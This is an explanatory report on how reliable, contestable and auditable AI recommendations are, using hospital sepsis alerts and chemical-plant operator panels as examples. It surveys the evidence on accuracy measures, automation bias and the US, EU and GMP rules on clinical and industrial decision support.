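# Reliability, contestability and auditability of AI recommendations in medicine and industry

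## What an AI recommendation is and what is asked of it

An AI recommendation is a diagnosis, action or setting that a trained model proposes and a person may accept or reject. In hospitals, such models estimate a patient's risk of deterioration or suggest a diagnosis. In process plants, they predict when a machine will need maintenance, detect early signs of a fault and propose settings. The person who receives the advice usually cannot check the calculation behind it and often has little time to try. Hospitals, plant owners and regulators therefore want to know how often the advice is right (reliability), whether anyone can effectively challenge it (contestability), and whether an outsider could later work out what happened (auditability).

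Two systems serve as examples. A sepsis alert on a hospital ward warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dysregulated and often fatal response to infection. A panel in the control room of a chemical plant shows the operator on shift a likely fault and a suggested response.

### From data to action

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studies a sepsis alert called COMPOSER in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Once an hour, software collects each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication from the electronic health record. A neural network converts them into a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. If the score exceeds a threshold, a warning appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the inputs that contributed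 most to the score. The nurse chooses one of three replies: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the doctor immediately. Treatment starts only when a doctor orders it.

Much depends on what happens outside the model. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found that only about one alert in five was correct at that setting, so the nurse has to separate the correct alerts from the false ones. A reply silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours. The alert appears only if someone opens the chart. On a general ward, where staff may record observations only intermittently, the hourly score would also use old readings more often.

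In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model projected from the preceding period. The study had no randomised control group, and the reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. The study also measured the effect of the whole intervention, including staff training and heightened awareness, so the AI model's share of the improvement is unknown.

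*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that supports operators in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Process readings feed an influence diagram, a probabilistic model of causes, actions and consequences based partly on expert knowledge of the plant. It predicts a failure before the alarm sounds, identifies the root cause and selects the relevant step of the operating procedure. If that step requires a manual controller setting, a second model, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), computes the value. The panel shows the exact value only if it falls within an interval given by the influence diagram; otherwise it shows just the interval. An operator who agrees with the suggestion acknowledges it and makes the change by hand.

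Naming the fault does not settle what to do about it, as *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on language-model agents for chemical plants, points out. An influence diagram makes the extra step explicit. For each possible action *a* it computes an expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here *h* runs over the possible faults, P(h | e) is the probability of a fault given the evidence *e*, and U(a, h) measures how good or bad the result of action *a* would be if *h* were the true fault. The panel recommends the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose pressure is falling in the methanol tank, and the evidence gives a 70% probability to a failed pressure controller and 30% to a failed nitrogen supply. Adjusting the nitrogen flow by hand scores 0 if the controller has failed and −100 if the supply has. Switching to the backup supply scores −20 if the controller has failed and −10 if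 the supply has. The expected utilities are −30 and −17, so the panel recommends the backup supply even though a controller fault is more likely. An operator who disagrees may be disputing the probabilities or the values, and an engineer would have to answer those two complaints differently. The sepsis alert's threshold also contains a value judgement, because it trades missed cases against false alarms.

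### Advice and automatic control

An AI recommendation changes nothing until a person acts on it, whereas an automatic controller can open a valve when pressure rises without anyone's consent. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) applies this distinction to operational technology, the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and run physical processes. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), wrote this voluntary guidance. It allows a passive system's recommendations to go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. It calls for more caution with active systems, which directly influence control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. A single product can move from advice to control. For example, Abbas and colleagues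 propose an extended panel that estimates whether the operator is coping and, if not, offers to automate part of the recovery.

Advice can still hurt people, whether staff follow it, ignore it or never receive it. The best evidence on following it comes from *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial in five Saudi hospitals. The alert applied a simple rule to breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, so it was not strictly an AI recommendation, but it reached nurses and doctors in much the same way. According to Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, the risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert after statistical adjustment, although the raw rates were almost identical (3.2% with it and 3.1% without). Among patients who triggered an alert, 81% received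 new antibiotics where staff could see it and 72% where it was hidden. New infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotic treatment, were more common with the alert (adjusted odds ratio 1.30), and so was new kidney replacement therapy (1.20). The trial ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes all of these differences less certain, but they are consistent with the alert leading staff to treat more patients more intensively.

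In the formaldehyde simulator, participants with the panel reacted and recovered faster and kept closer to the prescribed settings than those without it. But they were worse at stabilising the plant as a whole and scored lower on situational awareness, although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Eye tracking showed that they focused on the suggestion box and looked less at the written procedures. This evidence is weak because the study had only 47 participants and the analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

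Ignoring sound advice can also harm patients. Adams and colleagues studied another trained sepsis alert, TREWS, in five hospitals. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so part of the gap may reflect busier shifts or less clear-cut patients. Staff have reasons for ignoring alerts. In *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, some complained of frequent false positives and the fatigue that follows.

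Missing advice is harder to notice. The review of intensive care reports that the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed commercial product, had a sensitivity of 33% in an independent validation, so it gave no warning for about two in three septic patients. Staff who have come to rely on alerts may feel reassured when none appears. Outages have the same effect. According to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, was running 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, which left about 29 hours of downtime. CISA warns that plant operators may come to depend on AI in a similar way, and that they may overlook safety-critical information it has missed and lose the skill of running equipment by hand.

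### The layers of a plant's computer systems

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue Model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices connected directly to the physical process up to the company's business network. CISA gives examples of AI at each level.

| Level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models and for spotting deviations |
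| 1: Local controllers | Programmable controllers that regulate a line or process | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help hold a safe state |
| 2: Local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one line or process | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (stores of past process data) | Maintenance predictions; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
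| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Corporate computing | Workflow tools, language models, analysis of exported plant data |

The control-room panel spans levels 2 and 3. It reads live data and appears on the operator's screens, while CISA lists decision support under level 3. The level matters because a model at a lower level has a more direct route to valves and motors and a stricter time limit. A connection can also let an attacker in, so CISA prefers sending data out of the plant network to the model over giving the model standing access. The sepsis alert's score, by contrast, can affect the patient only through a member of staff.

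CISA finds predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, and it advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. Researchers are nevertheless testing language models closer to the industrial process. *From Detection to Action* (2026) addresses alarm floods, in which many alarms in quick succession overwhelm operators, and examines whether language-model agents can draw up recovery plans and validate them before execution. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) limits a model to a bounded set of actions on a simulated plant and checks those actions with a programmatic validator and a forward simulation.

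### Intended use, roles and kinds of model

Any claim about a system's performance applies to an intended use, meaning the documented task, users, population or process, and inputs for which someone has tested and approved the system. The evidence for COMPOSER comes from adults in emergency departments, with nurses reading the alert. Moving the model to a ward changes the patients and the timing of the data, so the San Diego results are only weak evidence of how it would perform there. For the control-room panel, the intended use would specify the process unit, the range of operating conditions and the sensors that must be working.

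The provider is the organisation that develops or supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In a pilot at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell is the provider of a control-room assistant and TotalEnergies is the deployer. UC San Diego was both provider and deployer of COMPOSER. The provider knows how the model was built, while the deployer knows the local patients or process and decides who responds to the advice. Legal duties also depend on these roles. Providers and deployers can get different results when they test the same system. Boussina and colleagues note that researchers at the University of Michigan measured substantially worse performance from Epic's sepsis model at their own institution than Epic had reported. CISA advises plant owners to agree on responsibilities with suppliers in advance and to expect notice from any vendor that learns its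 AI can give improper advice.

A static model's parameters do not change during use. A deterministic output is the same whenever the input is the same. Neither property implies the other. A language model can be static and still answer the same question differently on two occasions, because developers usually build in randomness. A model that retrains every night may be deterministic on any given day and yet score an identical patient differently a week later. Reproducing an output can also require past data as well as the current input. The controller value in the formaldehyde panel, for example, depends on recent readings and control actions. A static model can also become less accurate as the patients or the process around it change, which is called drift.

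### Reliability, contestability and auditability

Reliability is the degree to which recommendations are correct and consistent under the stated conditions of use, with known limits. The ward alert would be unreliable if it regularly missed sepsis after surgery because the model was trained on emergency admissions, and nobody had measured how often. The panel would be unreliable if engineers changed the catalyst and it kept diagnosing faults from the old pattern of temperatures. Knowing the limits is as important as knowing the error rate. An alert that is wrong four times in five may be good enough to make a nurse check the patient, but far too poor to start antibiotics on its own. A system can also give no recommendation when a case falls outside its limits. COMPOSER, described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and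 colleagues, 2021), is designed to mark unfamiliar cases as indeterminate.

Contestability means that a user or an affected person can, in practice, challenge a recommendation and have it reconsidered. This requires more than the freedom to disregard advice. A nurse can override the alert by selecting "no infection suspected", but if no one reviews such replies, the same mistaken alert will return for the next similar patient. A patient who received unnecessary antibiotics may not know that there was an alert to challenge. In the control room, contestability fails if the operator can acknowledge or ignore a suggestion but cannot record why it is wrong, or if the only engineer able to review it works office hours.

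Auditability means that an independent person can reconstruct from records what was recommended, on what basis, and what was done. The ward alert is not auditable if the hospital keeps the score without keeping both the laboratory values available at that hour and the model version. In San Diego, nurses left about 5.9% of alerts without choosing a reply, so the reply log contains no record of what they thought in those cases. The panel is not auditable if the plant's log shows that a valve moved but not which suggestion was on the screen at the time, or if the AI and the operator share one login. CISA recommends logging timestamps, inputs and outputs under an identity used only by the AI.

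Reliability, contestability and auditability depend on one another. A family challenging a treatment decision, or an operator blamed for a shutdown, needs a record of what the system recommended. Without it, the dispute rests on what people remember. If someone collects these challenges, they reveal errors that do not show up in routine accuracy figures. Good records do not, however, make an unreliable system safe. A complete log of a panel that misdiagnoses faults lets investigators explain an accident, but it prevents the next one only if someone with the authority to change or withdraw the system reads it.

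### How the hospital and the plant differ

On the ward, the patient bears most of the harm but does not use the system. Patients may not know that it exists; the San Diego study had ethics approval with a waiver of informed consent. In a plant, the operators and maintenance workers who use the advice may be close to the hazard, people living nearby may also be exposed, and the company pays for lost production. Users can object more easily than the other people affected. Nurses, doctors and operators can refuse a suggestion on the spot. Patients can question a treatment but seldom the alert behind it, and a plant's neighbours usually have no access to the control room.

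Hospitals have many more cases to study than industrial plants do. The San Diego departments recorded 6,340 encounters that met the definition of sepsis in 28 months. The outcomes are ambiguous, though, because that definition depends partly on whether doctors took blood cultures and gave at least four days of antibiotics. An alert that prompts more cultures and antibiotics can therefore add patients to the sepsis group, and if those patients are less ill, the group's death rate falls even if the alert saves no one. Patients before and after the launch had similar severity scores, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only 3 of the 11 studies it reviewed had measured the results of using an alert in practice. Industrial plants record temperatures and pressures continuously,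 but serious faults are rare. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports preliminary results from the companies involved, in which the Port Arthur system had forecast five potential events. That is far too few to estimate an error rate. Much of the evidence on control-room advice therefore comes from simulators.

The time available also differs. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, covers a randomised hospital project in which a sepsis warning combined with a message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Even 2.3 hours is usually long enough to examine the patient and ask a colleague. The Port Arthur forecasts came an average of 12 minutes before the alarm, and in that time the operator has to judge the suggestion, choose a response and let the process react.

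## Which rules apply in hospitals and in plants

No single law covers AI recommendations in either hospitals or plants. A sepsis alert falls mainly under medical-device law, because its purpose is to detect a disease. A control-room panel falls under whatever law covers the equipment it belongs to, and that law may have no provisions on AI. Much of the practical detail is in guidance, where authorities tell developers and users what they expect without creating new legal duties.

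The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) when it treats software that advises clinicians as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed and narrowed parts of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Medicine manufacturers are waiting for the final text of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft annex on AI for the guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, brings together the authorities that inspect medicine factories.

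| Instrument | Scope | Legal force | Status in late 2026 | Properties it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law, section 520(o)(1)(E) | Software that advises health professionals | Binding | In force since 2016 | Contestability, as a condition of exemption |
| FDA guidance on decision support | How the agency reads that section | Non-binding | Final; current version dated 29 January 2026 | Contestability; some reliability |
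| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI in certain regulated products and listed uses | Binding | Act in force; duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Reliability and auditability; contestability mainly through human oversight |
| EU medical-device regulations | Medical devices, including diagnostic software | Binding | In force | Mainly reliability |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Binding | AI requirements due to apply by 2 August 2028 | As in the AI Act, once the Commission adds them |
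| Draft GMP Annex 22 | Trained models in critical steps of medicine manufacturing | Guideline for manufacturers and inspectors | Draft; final text planned for early 2027 | Reliability and auditability |
| Guidance from CISA and partner agencies | AI in operational technology | Voluntary | Published in 2025 | Reliability and auditability |

### When US law treats clinical advice as a device

If software is a medical device, FDA can require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

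1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
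4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

Criterion 1 depends partly on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as medical information and continuous glucose monitor readings as a pattern, and acknowledges a continuum between them. It generally does not count routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters as a pattern, but it does count hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate readings as one in its example of software that looks for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. COMPOSER's hourly sepsis scores closely resemble that example, even if nurses take some of the readings less regularly.

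Under criterion 2, an input's relevance to patient care should rest on well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies. This could be difficult for trained models to meet, because their predictions sometimes depend on details that appear in no guideline. If a sepsis model relied on the hour a doctor ordered a blood test, its developer might struggle to cite accepted evidence for using that input.

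Software that advises patients or their carers fails Criterion 3 and remains a device. FDA reads the criterion as also excluding software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive, or that aims to replace the professional's judgement. Software that lists treatment options meets the criterion, whether or not it ranks them, but until this year software that gave a single recommendation did not. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that FDA was forcing developers to add artificial choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course.

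Under its January 2026 guidance, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. This means that it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption, because in FDA's view the function still fails criterion 3, and the agency could change its policy without a change in the statute.

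The examples in the guidance show that the concession is narrow. Under it, software may recommend one specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, full oversight applies. Software may predict a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from blood pressure, weight, smoking history and a blood test, but not the risk of an event in the next 24 hours.

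The change does not help the sepsis alert. FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. Such an alert gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. FDA considers the professional unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, so the alert also fails criterion 4, which the change does not cover. The example also covers software without AI, so in the United States the simple rule that Arabi and colleagues tested in Saudi hospitals would be a device, as would COMPOSER's neural network.

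A developer might avoid device regulation by changing the software's intended use. The developer would have a much better case if the software listed possible follow-up tests for a doctor to consider at a routine visit, used separate laboratory results and gave reasons for its suggestions, but it would then no longer serve the purpose of a sepsis alert.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That seems right for urgent hospital alerts. The guidance is not binding, so a developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute. The statute allows the government to bring an exempt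 function back under device law if it finds, after notice and a comment period, that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, write technical documentation, build in logging, give deployers instructions, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Deployers must, among other things, assign competent people to oversee the system.

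A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The second is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure.

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have begun. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the duties for systems that are high-risk through Annex I start on 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises businesses that the extension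 gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

The high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant start date. According to the European Union's explanatory recitals, a system's market date is when the first unit of its type and model reached the market. If a supplier sells one copy of a sepsis alert in July 2028, it can therefore go on selling the same design to other hospitals for years without meeting these duties. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030, so the legal status of a public hospital could matter.

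Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), an AI device may have to satisfy both the device regulations and the AI Act. Under the classification rules for medical devices, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify products. A commercial sepsis alert would therefore normally be high-risk from August 2028.

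Under the amended Act, the provider follows the device-law procedure for both sets of rules, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. Notified bodies that already certify devices may do this for a transitional period if they have the necessary competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law or another Section A law already gives equal or better protection, so that providers can skip the duplicate duty in the AI Act. Until it does, providers cannot be sure which AI Act duties will still apply separately.

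### Is a panel that only optimises output high-risk?

Suppose a company sells a panel that suggests temperatures and feed rates to increase a chemical plant's output. The panel does not diagnose faults, and the operator can reject any suggestion. Whether it is high-risk depends first on whether it counts as a "safety component", a term the European Union redefined in July 2026.

A component now qualifies as a safety component if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, user assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if the system's failure would endanger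 health and safety.

The company can therefore rule out the first ground by selling the panel purely as an optimiser, but not the second. If the panel's worst possible suggestion would only produce a batch that fails its specification, the panel is not a safety component. If a wrong temperature could start a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction produces more heat, the panel may be a safety component however the company markets it.

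Most plants lie between these cases, because an operator has to accept the suggestion and an automatic shutdown system may stop the reaction if the operator makes a mistake. The new text does not settle whether to assess the panel's failure with or without those protections. Counting every protection would leave Article 6(1b) with little effect on advisory systems, since a person can always refuse advice. Ignoring them all would make almost any panel that suggests a temperature or pressure a safety component. A hazard analysis of the actual process is a better basis for a provider's classification than the presence of an operator, though two careful providers could still reach different answers.

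The definition includes danger to property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser that could wreck a catalyst bed if it failed, but could not injure anyone, therefore seems to fall within the definition but outside Article 6(1a). CMS's *The European Commission stakeholder consultation on high-risk AI systems* explains that the Act required the Commission to issue guidelines with examples of high-risk and other systems by 2 February 2026. Any guidelines that met the deadline would predate the new definition.

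A safety component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that needs independent assessment under a listed law, or has a use listed in Annex III. A panel sold separately to a chemical plant may meet neither condition. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so the same software could be high-risk in a gas supply network but not in a formaldehyde plant.

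Machinery used to be the most obvious product link between industrial AI and the AI Act. The European Union has moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, and most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, covering the Act's technical requirements, quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The rules for pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in chemical plants, remain in Section A.

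| Optimising panel | Safety component? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion can only waste material | No | Not high-risk |
| A wrong suggestion could cause an injury; sold separately for use in an ordinary chemical plant | Probably | Usually not high-risk, because no listed product or use is involved |
| The same danger; built into pressure equipment that needs independent assessment | Probably | High-risk; AI Act duties from 2 August 2028 |
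| The same danger; built into machinery that needs independent assessment | Probably | High-risk, but the duties come through the Machinery Regulation |

In most cases, a panel that only optimises output is not high-risk. The fault-diagnosis panel in the formaldehyde simulator is more likely to be a safety component, because it is meant to help operators prevent a failure from getting worse. But if it is a separate product in an ordinary chemical plant, the high-risk duties may not apply to it either. The legal classification of a plant's advice system is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the system could do.

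Some obligations still apply to a panel outside the high-risk category. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, considering their training and the setting. The European Union softened this duty in July, so employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Medicines manufacturing and the dispute over generative AI

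If a chemical plant makes the active ingredient of a medicine, its advice panel may also fall under GMP. *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI*, a report from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, describes how inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) prepared the draft Annex 22 with PIC/S. The Commission opened a consultation on it in July 2025. Once adopted, the annex would be a guideline rather than a statute, but it would carry considerable weight because manufacturers must comply with GMP to keep their licences and inspectors use the GMP guide to judge compliance.

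The draft covers trained models in critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model that suggests a crystallisation temperature would be critical if the temperature affected the ingredient's purity, while one that predicts when an office printer will need service would not be. For critical applications, PIC/S accepts only static models with deterministic outputs, so under the draft manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models there. In non-critical applications, manufacturers may use them if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

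EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page on a workshop about the annex, reports that responses to the consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI and language models in medicines manufacturing. *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), asked the drafters to make clear that quality risk management applies to AI. The draft already includes the principle that manufacturers should scale their work to the risk. Applying that principle consistently would count against excluding a whole class of models, because a language model that sorts deviation reports into five categories poses a different risk from one that writes a batch instruction.

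The draft's reasoning from determinism can also be challenged. A manufacturer can fix the version of a language model and turn off the deliberate randomness in its answers, which makes the outputs much more repeatable, though not always identical. Repeatability also does not make an answer correct, since a deterministic model can give the same wrong temperature every time.

The better argument for exclusion is that a language model's errors are harder to test for and may go undetected. If a model can only accept or reject a vial, a manufacturer can count its errors on a representative set of vials. A language model can produce many different answers, including plausible but invented data, so a test set covers far fewer of the ways it might fail. Some manufacturing errors are also hard to notice later, since a patient cannot see an impurity in a tablet. Human review helps less if reviewers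 come to trust fluent answers. These concerns justify strict limits on open-ended outputs, but they are weaker for a language model restricted to a small set of answers, which a manufacturer could test much like any other classifier.

EMA held its workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to examine whether safeguards could make a more permissive approach workable. Experts from industry, universities and regulators were to present evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group was to review it in private on the second. The agency asked whether guardrails, technical controls that block or flag unsuitable outputs, can reliably catch fabricated data and wrong recommendations. It also asked how guardrails would stay effective after a model update, what evidence would prove they work, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight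 would be enough. It also asked about cloud services, where a manufacturer may not control the guardrails or see when the supplier changes them.

EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, lists Annex 22 for publication in early 2027. The agency set that timetable before it had heard the experts, and a major change to the treatment of generative AI could require more work. For now, a manufacturer planning a new system has to allow for both outcomes. A static, deterministic model is the safer choice for critical work because it fits the draft and would presumably remain acceptable under a more permissive final text.

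### Guidance for other industrial plants

The voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies applies to a wider range of plants than any of the rules above. It can become legally binding indirectly, for example if a plant owner writes its recommendations into a purchase contract. Its advice against using language models for safety decisions resembles the exclusion in the draft Annex 22, but an inspector cannot withdraw a refinery's licence for ignoring that advice.

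General safety law still applies to such plants. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard requires many sites with hazardous chemicals to analyse their hazards and review changes in technology, equipment and procedures before making them. The EU's Seveso III Directive requires operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances to have a policy for preventing major accidents. A plant that lets an AI panel influence how operators run a reactor may have changed its procedures enough to need a new review, even though neither law was written for AI.

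## Reliability: accuracy, confidence and withholding advice

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but overall accuracy can mislead when the predicted event is rare. If 7% of patients develop sepsis, an alert that never fires is correct for the other 93% but detects none of the cases. Hospitals and industrial plants therefore need several measures of performance, and they need to know when a system should give no advice.

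### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

A test of an alert has four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an alert for a patient who has sepsis, and a false positive (FP) is an alert for one who does not. A false negative (FN) is a septic patient without an alert, and a true negative (TN) is a patient with neither. Three ratios summarise the counts:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of septic patients who trigger an alert.
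- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without sepsis who trigger none.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients, of whom 7% have sepsis, and uses an alert with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
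| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

The alert is right 23 times and wrong 158 times, so its PPV is about 13%. It goes off for 33% of patients with sepsis and only 17% of those without it, but false alerts outnumber true ones because there are 13 times as many patients without sepsis. An alert raises a patient's probability of sepsis from 7% to 13%, and no alert lowers it only to about 6%, so a nurse learns little from either.

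The PPV depends on the prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 33% in a unit where 20% of patients had sepsis and about 4% in a unit where 2% did. A general ward therefore cannot use a supplier's PPV from an intensive care unit to predict what proportion of its own alerts will be correct.

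Serious plant faults are usually much rarer than sepsis. Suppose a control-room panel checks a reactor hourly, or 8,760 times a year, and a fault is developing during four of those checks. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, the panel would give about 4 correct warnings and 88 false ones. To make half of its warnings correct, engineers would have to raise the specificity to about 99.96%. One faulty sensor can affect many consecutive checks, so false warnings often come in runs, and the operator may experience fewer than 88 separate episodes. Even 88 false warnings a year would be manageable if the operator only had to look at a gauge each time, but not if each one shut down the plant.

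### The Epic Sepsis Model

The percentages in the hospital example come from a test of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by the health-records company Epic Systems. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports that the stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019 and that 2,552 of them involved sepsis. The hospital's alert threshold was within the range Epic suggested. The study reported a PPV of 12% rather than 13% because the exact prevalence was 6.6%.

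The researchers also measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC describes how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, but it does not show how many alerts will be wrong at the threshold a hospital uses. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, therefore recommends also reporting sensitivity and PPV at clinically relevant thresholds.

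Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. A member of the research team says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Later external tests of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The study with the highest value also used diagnosis codes.

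Another problem was that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already suspected an infection. A high score at that point may be correct, but it gives the doctor no new information. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

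Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. For comparison, they set the threshold in each system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

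| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

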